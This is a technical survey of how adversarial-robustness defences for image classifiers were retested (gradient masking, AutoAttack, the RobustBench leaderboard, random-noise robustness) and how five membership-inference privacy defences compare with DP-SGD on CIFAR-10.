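In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed that these defences withstood white-box attacks but did not prove it. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly under each paper's own threat model. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

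Thermometer encoding, one of the six, shows how masking arises. It replaces each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a row of ones and zeros that show which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 doesn't change the row, so the gradient there is zero. Raising it to 0.71 flips a digit, and there is no gradient at the jump. The designers wrote a special attack for these codes, used it in adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with r just under 8.

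One of their own results suggested that this figure was too high. Altered images prepared against a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access to the encoded network should do at least as well. Athalye and colleagues passed images through the real encoding but replaced its steps with a smooth ramp when they computed gradients. This attack reduced robust accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% of adversarial training alone. The encoding had made adversarial training less effective because the network had been trained against a weak attack.

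Another of the nine defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers had considered it computationally impossible to attack the whole range of random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned such failures into a checklist. Besides a threat model and adaptive attacks, it asks researchers to publish their code and trained networks. (Athalye's team had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them.) Several items test the attack rather than the defence:

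- Double the number of attack steps and confirm that the attack does not succeed more often.
- Try at least 10,000 random changes to each image. If they fool the network more often than the gradient attack does, the gradient attack is not working.
- Run any new attack on a defence that is already known to be broken.
- Do not test only with the attack that the network saw in training.

The checklist comes with a warning that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could meet all of them, and adversarial training, the strongest defence at the time, did not meet every one.

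By 2020, nearly all new defences were tested against an adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented them all. They chose each one to illustrate a different idea, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but they did not leave out any defence that resisted. Many of the original tests had fallen short because researchers reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without fitting it to their own.

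One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to mask gradients. In each layer of the network, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are the largest, making the output jump. As the change grows, the loss alternates between flat stretches and jumps. The gradient describes only the flat stretch where the image lies, so an attack that follows it makes little progress. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image, which reveals the overall slope across many jumps. The designers had claimed 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained network with this defence, but 100 steps of the new attack reduced it to 0.16%.

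### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, an automatic attack intended to remove the errors that researchers make when they set up a standard attack by hand. Croce and Hein offered it as the minimum test for a new defence and expected stronger attacks to follow. Their position is therefore compatible with the conclusion Tramèr and colleagues had published a month earlier, that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

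A badly chosen step size is a common error. AutoAttack's version of the gradient attack starts with a step size of twice the radius and checks progress at fixed points. It halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. The search covers a wide area at first and then concentrates on the most promising part.

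The choice of loss causes another error. A network computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If someone multiplied all the raw scores by 1,000, the network's answers would stay the same, and so would its true robustness. But the probability of the leading class would come so close to 1 that the computer would round the gradient to zero, and the attack would fail. Croce and Hein therefore use a ratio of differences between scores:

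loss = −(z_y − largest score of any other class) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class has a score of 10 and the next two have 7 and 5, the loss is −3/5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 does not change the loss. The attack succeeds when the loss is above zero. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 79.7% when the gradient attack used cross-entropy and 41.2% when it used a version of the ratio loss.

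AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to change into successful adversarial examples:

1. the self-adjusting gradient attack with cross-entropy
2. the same attack with the ratio loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer
4. Square Attack, which ignores gradients and searches at random, with 5,000 queries per image.

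The settings are the same for every network and dataset, so the user has nothing to tune. Using different attacks matters because a single attack can fail badly. One network kept 89.5% robust accuracy against the first attack and 0% against the second.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that give the same answer each time they see an image. Robust accuracy came out lower than reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for 8. In the remaining case, the original researchers had used a far more expensive attack, and the results differed by 0.03 points. Six CIFAR-10 results show what this did to the ranking:

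| Training method | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.4% |
| Early stopping | 58.0% | 53.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.0% |

Three methods that had seemed far better than standard adversarial training turned out to be worse. Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, but that cannot explain drops of 24 to 32 points.

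### Which defences RobustBench accepts

RobustBench admits only classifiers on which AutoAttack is likely to work. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds:

- **Classifiers with zero gradients**, such as those that use thermometer encoding. They defeat gradient attacks, and the tricks that get round them differ from one defence to the next.
- **Classifiers that use randomness when they answer.** Averaging the gradient often works against them, but not always. Robust accuracy is also harder to define when the answer varies. Tramèr and colleagues found a classifier that got the same unaltered image wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could simply resubmit it until the classifier made a mistake.
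- **Classifiers that run an optimisation for every image.** Defense-GAN, for example, searches for a similar image that a generator can produce and classifies that instead. Computing gradients through the search is very difficult or expensive.

Croce and colleagues concede that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and would lift the exclusions if someone developed a reliable standard test. Until then, a defence's absence from RobustBench is not evidence that it fails.

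AutoAttack can miss weaknesses even in accepted classifiers. A k-Winners-Take-All network with a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4% had a robust accuracy of 18.5% under AutoAttack, which fell to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, and its success on many images where the gradient attacks had failed was the warning sign. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and if one of them gives a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, the ranking uses the lower figure.

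### What the top of the leaderboard compares

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard for r = 8 has 99 entries, and Bartoldson and colleagues hold two of the first six places. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation to a network that somebody else has trained. *Robust Principles* (2023) concerns network design, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) concerns the quality of synthetic training images. *MixedNUTS* (2024) combines a robust network with an ordinary one.

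| Rank | Entry | Network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2 | *MeanSparse* | the same, with an added operation | 300 million | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 4 | *Robust Principles* | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% |
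| 5 | *Better Diffusion Models* | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 6 | *MixedNUTS* | ResNet-152 and WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 95.19% | 69.71% |

The numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and width. No two entries in the table use both the same network and the same training data, so the ranking does not show which training method is best.

Sorting by robust accuracy alone also hides the trade-off with clean accuracy. *MixedNUTS* has 4.0 points less robust accuracy than the first entry but 1.5 points more clean accuracy. Only three of the 99 entries are on the Pareto frontier: the first, the sixth and the eighth. The eighth, which also combines an ordinary and a robust network, has 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy. The first entry dominates the second through fifth.

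Some papers have several entries, which can be compared to estimate how much network size and data matter. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained three networks of different sizes with 100 million synthetic images each. The largest has 66.1% robust accuracy and ranks 12th, while the smallest has 58.5% and ranks 37th. The 7.6-point difference is larger than the gap between first and eleventh place.

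*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra images. The extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1% and robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%, a difference of 34 places in the ranking. Croce and colleagues mark entries that use extra data because it gives "a clear advantage". But the mark does not cover synthetic images, presumably because the generator was trained on CIFAR-10 itself. The top entry is therefore still a network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, even when entries marked as using extra data are filtered out.

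The number of synthetic images is also an unreliable measure of the advantage. With the same WideResNet-70-16 design, *Better Diffusion Models* reached 70.7% robust accuracy with 50 million images, while *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reached 66.1% with 100 million. The first paper's better generator probably explains much of the gap, although the two teams' methods may have differed in other ways too.

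The leaderboard has no column for the computation used in training. Three of the entries ranked between 78th and 82nd come from papers on making adversarial training faster. Their robust accuracies, from 43.2% to 44.8%, are close to the 44.0% of standard adversarial training at rank 79. If the faster methods need much less computation, that is a useful result, but they look like failures in the ranking.

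The limit on the attacker also varies slightly. For a few entries, including TRADES, the radius is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 7.9 rather than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. TRADES loses about 32 points of accuracy as the radius grows from zero to 7.9, or about 4 points per unit, so increasing the radius to 8 would lower its accuracy by perhaps 0.4 points. TRADES, at rank 67, is only 0.24 points ahead of the network at rank 69, which was tested at 8, so testing both at the same radius could reverse their order.

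### Training settings and the gaps between methods

Two 2020 papers on the leaderboard examine how to run adversarial training. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice and colleagues found that when adversarial training continues for too long, the network keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images. The remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network from before the decline. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang and colleagues examined routine settings such as weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights.

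The early-stopped network has 53.4% robust accuracy on RobustBench, 9.4 points more than the standard adversarially trained network from 2018. It is also twice as wide, which could explain part of the gain. Three other papers list networks of both widths, and in each case the wider one is ahead by only 0.7 or 0.8 points. If width helped the early-stopped network about as much, early stopping and any other differences in training account for more than 8 points.

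Most new methods differ by much less. The 26 entries from rank 40 to rank 65 are within 4.4 points of one another. The network from *Bag of Tricks* has 54.4% robust accuracy, ahead of *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, a new training method that has 53.7% with the same network design and no extra data. When a paper reports a gain of 1 or 2 points over adversarial training, readers therefore need to know when each team stopped training and how carefully it tuned the baseline.

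### Has the leaderboard become a target?

AutoAttack is public and its settings never change, so researchers can try variants of a defence until one scores well. Even without intending to cheat, they may keep a change that raises the score by obstructing AutoAttack rather than by making the network more robust.

Three leaderboard entries look like examples. Each adds a component to a network that is also listed without it, so one can compare the robust accuracy of the two. Two come from *MeanSparse*. The third adds a neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation.

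| Added component | Without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under a further attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MeanSparse*, on the first-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| *MeanSparse*, on the *Robust Principles* network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on a network from 2021 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

By AutoAttack alone, every component helped, and *MeanSparse* would rank first. After the further attacks, all three networks were less robust than the ones they were built from. The attack on *MeanSparse* used a smooth substitute for the part that blocks the gradient, the same technique that had broken thermometer encoding. The even simpler attack on the neural ODE block reused altered images that worked against the original network. AutoAttack's warning appears on the neural ODE entry but on neither *MeanSparse* entry, so the warning does not catch every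 case.

These failures are uncommon among the listed networks. For 16 of the 99 entries, another attack has produced a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, and the difference is less than 0.4 points in 12 of them. The other four are the three networks in the table and k-Winners-Take-All. AutoAttack seems dependable for conventional networks with adversarial training and less so when a defence adds an unusual component. However, researchers may not have tried very hard to find stronger attacks on the remaining 83 entries.

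The networks could also fit the CIFAR-10 test images too closely, since researchers have used those images for years. Croce and colleagues checked this by attacking the networks on other image collections with the same classes, including a newly gathered test set. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to score higher on these collections, so the general order does not depend on one set of images.

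The fixed radius is harder to defend. A network's rank doesn't measure its robustness to changes of 4 or 12, and some researchers were not aiming at r = 8. MMA training, for example, aims to protect each image up to the largest radius that image allows, instead of using the same radius for all. It ranks 84th, with 41.4% robust accuracy. A curve of robust accuracy against radius, which Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019, would show whether it does better at other radii.

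### Random changes instead of the worst case

In many applications, changes to an image come from poor lighting or a noisy sensor, and no attacker selects the worst one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured how often networks withstand random changes. For an image x with true class y, they estimate

probabilistic robustness at r = Pr[ f(x + δ) = y ]

where δ is a random change within the radius, and then average over the test images. They trained 229 networks with 13 methods on seven datasets. The table gives results for one network design on CIFAR-10. MART, ALP, CLP and KL-PGD are variants of adversarial training that use different losses.

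| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Random changes, r ≈ 8 | Random changes, r ≈ 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.1% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.5% |
| Standard adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.63% | 94.9% |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 49.0% | 99.55% | 94.6% |
| MART | 82.3% | 46.9% | 99.56% | 93.9% |
| ALP | 74.0% | 48.4% | 99.27% | 93.2% |
| CLP | 81.5% | 49.1% | 99.53% | 94.5% |
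| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 99.63% | 94.7% |

The six adversarially trained networks rank differently under AutoAttack and under random changes of the same size. KL-PGD has the lowest robust accuracy under AutoAttack but ties for first under random changes, while CLP drops from first to fifth. The differences also shrink from 4.3 points under AutoAttack to less than 0.4 under random changes, which is too little to justify a ranking. If random noise is the main concern, clean accuracy is a better basis for choosing between these networks, and KL-PGD's is almost 14 points higher than ALP's.

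Random tests cannot replace attacks when someone is trying to fool the system. The network trained with random noise withstands 99% of random changes but no attacks. Carlini and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a capable attacker would look for it directly.

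Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves resistance to random changes "for free", and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. Their measure supports this partly because it covers only images that the network classified correctly before the change, whereas AutoAttack's figure covers all test images. ALP misclassifies 26% of unaltered images, and none of those errors count against its 99.27% for random changes.

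Multiplying each figure by the network's clean accuracy gives roughly the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly after a random change. For r ≈ 8, that share is about 93% for both the ordinary network and the noise-trained network, and 87% for KL-PGD, the best of the adversarially trained networks. For r ≈ 31, the share drops to 45% for the ordinary network and 66% for the noise-trained one, while KL-PGD still has 83%. Adversarial training therefore raises the share of correct answers under heavy noise but lowers it under light noise.

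## Five privacy defences retested against differentially private training

Research on privacy defences has needed the same kind of correction as research on robustness. Several proposed defences seemed to resist membership inference while keeping more accuracy than DP-SGD, the standard method of differentially private training. Aerni and colleagues rebuilt five of them, designed stronger attacks on them and concluded that none could compete with well-tuned DP-SGD.

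### How DP-SGD works and why it costs accuracy

In ordinary training, the program averages the gradients of all the photographs in a batch and moves the weights accordingly. An unusual photograph, such as a ship on land, can have a large gradient and so a large effect on the weights. DP-SGD limits that effect at every step:

1. Draw a batch of B photographs at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each photograph.
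3. Clip the gradients by scaling down any that is longer than a limit C until its length is C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise, with standard deviation m · C, to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by B and adjust the weights.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

With gᵢ for the gradient of photograph i, the weights therefore move along

(1/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

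After clipping, any one photograph can change the sum by at most C. If the noise multiplier m is large enough, the noise hides a change of that size. The running total is possible because differential privacy composes. Cyffers (2025) explains in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that one can compute an overall ε for a series of private steps even when each step uses the results of earlier ones. The simplest method adds up the ε of every step. Practitioners use a privacy accountant, a program that gives a tighter total, partly because a photograph outside a step's batch cannot affect that step.

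The noise costs accuracy because every weight receives its own share of it. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector has a length of about 1,000 · m · C. With m = 1 and a batch of 2,048, the clipped gradients add up to a length of at most 2,048 · C, and usually much less because they point in different directions. The noise can then be larger than the signal. Clipping does further damage, since it weakens the large gradients of rare images that the network has not yet learned to classify. On ImageNet, Cyffers contrasts 39.2% accuracy for private training at ε = 8 with about 90% for the best ordinary model. (Part of that gap may come from differences in network size and training data, as in comparisons of robust models with the best ordinary ones.)

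### Two bell curves for each photograph

The retest relied on LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, which compares the target network's score on a photograph with the scores of stand-in networks, or shadow models, trained with and without it. Each network assigns some probability p to the photograph's label, and the attacker converts it into a score:

s = log( p / (1 − p) )

The attacker converts the probabilities to these scores because the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, whereas the probabilities bunch up near 1. The attacker fits one normal curve, h_in, to the scores of the networks trained on the photograph and another, h_out, to the scores of the networks trained without it. The attack then computes h_in(s) / h_out(s), where s is the target network's score, and classifies the photograph as a member if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

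Suppose the first group of networks has a mean score of 6 on a mislabelled photograph, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second group has a mean of 2, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the target network's score is 5, which means 99.3% confidence, the ratio is 6.7 and membership is fairly likely. For an easy photograph, the means might be 7 and 6.8, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 7 then gives a ratio of only 1.02, although the network is even more confident.

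An offline version, which needs less compute, trains only networks that have not seen the photograph and measures how unusual the target's score would be for such a network.

### The five methods and the test

Four of the five methods come from peer-reviewed papers that aim to protect privacy:

- HAMP trains the network to be less confident. When it answers, it also replaces the probabilities with random ones that keep the classes in the same order.
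- RelaxLoss prevents the network from fitting its training images too closely. Whenever the average loss on a batch falls below a chosen level, the program adjusts the weights to raise it again.
- SELENA trains 25 "teacher" networks on overlapping parts of the data. For each photograph, a final "student" network learns only from teachers that were not trained on it.
- Data-free distillation trains a teacher on the private photographs and a generator that produces synthetic images. The student sees only the synthetic images and the teacher's answers to them.

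The fifth defence, self-supervised learning, is a general training technique. It first trains an encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, without labels. The encoder learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. A simple classifier then learns the labels from the encoder's outputs. Aerni and colleagues tested two variants, SimCLR and MoCo, to see whether a standard attack works on a model trained in this unusual way. They left out several well-known defences that other researchers had already broken.

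All the tests used CIFAR-10. Where a method had settings that control privacy, the researchers chose those that leaked least while keeping clean accuracy at 88% or more. For each method, they trained 64 networks. Every training set included the same 49,500 photographs, and each of the other 500 photographs appeared in exactly half of the sets. Each network served once as the target, with the other 63 as shadow models.

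This gives 64 × 500 = 32,000 guesses per method, half of them about photographs that were not in the target's training set. A false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% therefore allows 16 false accusations among 16,000, which is enough for a usable estimate but not a precise one. The count would vary by about 4 between repetitions even if the guesses were independent, and they are not quite, because each photograph appears in 64 of them. For SELENA, the researchers scored only 250 photographs, so the threshold is based on 8 false accusations.

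### How an average hides the victims

The designers of these methods had mostly measured leakage over a whole dataset, which can hide much higher leakage for individual examples. Aerni and colleagues demonstrated this with 20,000 undefended networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. Having this many networks let them compute a separate true positive rate (TPR) for each photograph, at a false positive rate of 0.1% for that photograph alone. The LiRA attack had a TPR of 4% over the whole dataset but 99.9% for the most exposed photograph.

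They also describe an imaginary defence called "name and shame". It publishes a 1 if one particular person's record is in the training set and a 0 if it is not, and releases nothing else. That person has no privacy at all. But over a dataset D,

TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

With 50,000 records and an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is at most 0.102%, which is barely better than guessing. Adding more records that the defence protects would make the defence look even better without making the victim any safer.

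Few researchers can train 20,000 networks for each defence, so the retest used canaries. Picking the most exposed photographs in the collection isn't enough, because exposure falls off quickly, and the TPR over the top 500 was only 63%. Many of the worst cases were atypical or had wrong labels, such as a picture of people labelled "truck". Aerni and colleagues therefore gave 500 random photographs random wrong labels. A network trained on such a picture tends to memorise the wrong label, while a network not trained on it gives that label a low probability. On undefended networks, these canaries leaked about as much as the single most exposed photograph, and measuring them took only 64 networks.

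The canaries must not make one another easier to learn. If all 500 were ships on land, the network would learn that ships can be on land, and no single picture would stand out. Random wrong labels avoid this because they have no common pattern to learn.

### Fitting the attack to the defence

LiRA relies on the network's probabilities, which HAMP randomises. Aerni and colleagues instead submitted 18 shifted or flipped copies of each photograph and recorded only whether the network's answer matched the photograph's label. A network trained on the photograph tends to match the label on more of the copies. This attack raised the TPR on mislabelled canaries by more than ten percentage points. LiRA did more than twice as well as this attack when the researchers switched off HAMP's randomisation, so a better attack on the full defence may exist.

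Self-supervised learning required a new attack and new canaries. The encoder never sees the labels, so a wrong label does not affect it. The new attack compared the encoder's outputs for altered versions of the same photograph, because an encoder gives more consistent outputs for images it was trained on. Measured on ordinary photographs, this raised the TPR for MoCo from 2.0% to 23.6%. Using ImageNet pictures, which look unlike anything in CIFAR-10, as canaries raised it to 65.0%.

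SELENA's designers had proved that the teachers reveal nothing about a photograph to someone who queries only that photograph, but the proof does not cover similar photographs. If the training data contain a cat labelled "dog" and a near-copy of the same picture, the student is trained on the near-copy using outputs from teachers that were trained on the mislabelled version, so it learns the wrong label. The TPR was 13.8% for mislabelled canaries without copies and 52.7% for those with a copy. The second figure was lower than it could have been because the copy was in the training set only half the time. When the researchers always included a copy, also with the wrong label, the TPR reached 99.7%.

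The designers had thought such pairs unlikely in real data. Aerni and colleagues found near-copies with different labels in CIFAR-10, but none in which both labels were wrong, so 52.7% is a more realistic estimate than 99.7%.

### DP-SGD at the same accuracy

No earlier evaluation of these five methods included a DP-SGD network with more than 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Researchers usually ran the original form of the algorithm with ε at 8 or below and reported that their own method was more accurate. A defence without a formal guarantee only has to withstand attacks in practice, and it is reasonable to judge DP-SGD by the same standard. Aerni and colleagues therefore reduced the noise until accuracy was comparable. They also adopted later improvements, such as computing each image's gradient from eight altered copies and averaging the weights over the course of training.

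The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, first for LiRA on ordinary photographs and then for the adapted attack on canaries.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Ordinary photographs | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
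| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 3,558 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.8 × 10⁸ | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

Data-free distillation leaks less than the other four methods on ordinary photographs, but on canaries it is second worst, with RelaxLoss leaking slightly more. The teacher's answers evidently carry information about individual photographs, although some researchers had argued that distillation is private because the synthetic images look nothing like the originals. RelaxLoss and the middle DP-SGD setting both have a TPR of 2.2% on ordinary photographs, but RelaxLoss leaks almost eight times as much on canaries and is less accurate.

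The values of ε are far too large to guarantee anything, because the guarantee depends on how large one photograph's gradient can be relative to the noise. At the 88.3% setting, m is 0.2, so a clipped gradient can be 5 times the standard deviation of the noise. At the 91.1% setting, m is 0.00625, so it can be 160 times the standard deviation. The batch there is also 32 times smaller, so the noise in the averaged gradient is the same at both settings. The formal analysis assumes an attacker who sees every noisy step, whereas the attacker in these tests sees only the finished network. It is an open question why so little noise protects canaries this well, and Aerni and colleagues call for a theory of leakage on natural data.

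At 91.1% accuracy, DP-SGD dominates HAMP, RelaxLoss and both self-supervised networks. Raising its accuracy by another 0.7 points increases the TPR on canaries from 9.5% to 63.2%, and at that setting SELENA dominates it. SELENA therefore stays on the Pareto frontier, though a TPR above 50% is too high for sensitive data.

The steep rise may reflect a limit on all methods. Feldman proved in 2020 that when data contain many rare cases, a classifier sometimes has to memorise individual labels to reach the best possible accuracy. Nobody has proved that this applies to CIFAR-10, but if it does, the last few points of accuracy come from memorising unusual photographs, which are also the ones that membership inference exposes.

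Pre-training on public images may offer a way round the limit. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that networks starting from a pre-trained model were more accurate and harder to attack. Aerni and colleagues excluded public data. Cyffers cautions that researchers often pre-train on ImageNet or CIFAR-100 and count only CIFAR-10 as private, although these collections overlap, so the reported ε can leave out some of the supposedly private content.

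Two features of the comparison favour DP-SGD. Aerni and colleagues attacked the self-supervised encoders directly, which requires access to the model's internals, whereas their attack on DP-SGD used only the finished network's outputs. They also trained HAMP and RelaxLoss without altered copies of the photographs, as the original papers did, but used altered copies for DP-SGD. Altered copies usually improve accuracy and reduce memorisation, so HAMP and RelaxLoss might have done better with them. This seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, but the experiment does not rule it out.

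### Retests on other data and with other statistics

CIFAR-10 is a single collection of small photographs. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, repeated part of the test on two more, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, again with 64 networks and 500 mislabelled canaries. (Zhang and Tramèr also worked on the original study.) They compared three attacks, all measured by TPR at an FPR of 0.1%:

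| Training | Simple attack, CIFAR-10 | Neighbour attack, CIFAR-10 | LiRA, CIFAR-10 | LiRA, CIFAR-100 | LiRA, CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% | 91.3% |
| RelaxLoss | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% | 98.3% | 78.5% |
| DP-SGD | 0.7% | 2.5% | 12.2% | 13.9% | 4.4% |

DP-SGD leaks far less than RelaxLoss on all three datasets. The CIFAR-10 columns also show how much leakage a weak attack can miss. RelaxLoss and DP-SGD look almost equally private under the simple attack, which uses one trained network and does not adjust for how hard each image is.

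The neighbour attack does not need shadow models. An image generator produces variations of a canary, called neighbours, such as similar pictures of dogs. The attacker uses the target network's scores on these neighbours to estimate how a network not trained on the canary would score it. The version in the table takes the neighbours' scores from an early snapshot of the network, so it suits an internal audit better than an outside attack.

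*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) raises two statistical objections to tests of this kind. One is that if every shadow model is trained on a random half of the same pool, the training sets overlap heavily and the models' scores vary less than they would with fresh data. The variance can fall by half, which makes the two bell curves look further apart. If a random member really scores higher than a random non-member 75% of the time, halving the variance would raise the measured figure to 83%.

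The training sets used to retest the five defences overlapped almost completely. Aerni and colleagues found similar results with fully reshuffled training sets, but those sets came from the same 50,000 photographs, so this check does not rule out bias from the overlap. Their figures are best read as measuring leakage to an attacker who already knows nearly all the training data. Differential privacy also assumes such an attacker. The retest used the same procedure for every defence, so any bias probably affects the size of the figures more than the ranking of the defences.

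The other objection is to using one threshold for all 500 canaries. The FPR is then 0.1% on average, but it may be much higher for some canaries than for others. Jälkö and colleagues warn that this can distort comparisons between defences, and show that offline LiRA avoids the problem by putting every record's score on the same scale. Rita and colleagues used offline LiRA and still found a wide gap between RelaxLoss and DP-SGD, which suggests that the threshold did not cause it.

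Researchers still report averages. *DIME (2026)*, a study of membership inference on image generators, used DP-SGD to train models on photographs of faces, with ε at 1, 4 and 10. Five attacks did no better than chance, and the study calls DP-SGD a "complete defense". At a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate fell from between 10% and 22% to at most 1.8%. But these results are averages over 1,000 training images, and "name and shame" would pass the same test. At ε = 1, the formal guarantee also covers the exposed individuals. At ε = 10, it permits a great deal of leakage, and an average cannot show whether any occurs.

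### Is the most exposed record the right thing to measure?

Aerni and colleagues judge a defence by the person it protects least. EU data protection law applies a similar standard, according to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models (2025)*, which links confident identification of training-set members to the law's test of whether someone is "reasonably likely" to single out a person.

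A hospital choosing between two models would also want to know how many patients each one exposes. Data-free distillation cuts the TPR on ordinary photographs from 13.4% for the undefended network to 1.3%, but on canaries only from 100.0% to 72.2%, so reporting only the canary result would hide most of this benefit. The two figures measure different things, and there is little reason to publish only one.

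Canaries are also artificial. Jälkö and colleagues point out that a deliberately mislabelled photograph may be easier or harder to detect than the most exposed real record. There is some evidence that the two are reasonably similar. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting (2025)* found that the most vulnerable records are outliers, far from the typical member of their class, and a mislabelled picture is an outlier of this sort. However, choosing canaries for a new defence is still guesswork. If Aerni and colleagues had used only mislabelled pictures, they would have measured a TPR of 13.8% for SELENA instead of 52.7%.

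*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that retraining the network considerably changes which records LiRA flags at very low false positive rates, although the ranking of records by risk is more stable. A data holder therefore can't rely on a single training run to identify whom to protect.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, doubt that membership inference is much of a threat at all, and warn that people who rely on it will give up accuracy for needlessly strong defences. Their main statistical point is that members are usually rare. If a share π of the people an attacker asks about are members, the share of accusations that are correct is

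precision = π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

They set π at 10% and consider an attack reliable only if its precision is at least 95%. At an FPR of 0.1%, that requires a TPR of about 17%. Even the undefended network in the retest would count as safe if judged by ordinary photographs, since a TPR of 13.4% gives a precision of 94%. All five methods fail when judged by canaries, with attack precision ranging from 97% for HAMP to 99% for RelaxLoss. DP-SGD passes at its two more private settings, with 75% and 91%. By this criterion, the five methods pass or fail depending on whether one measures the average record or the most exposed one.

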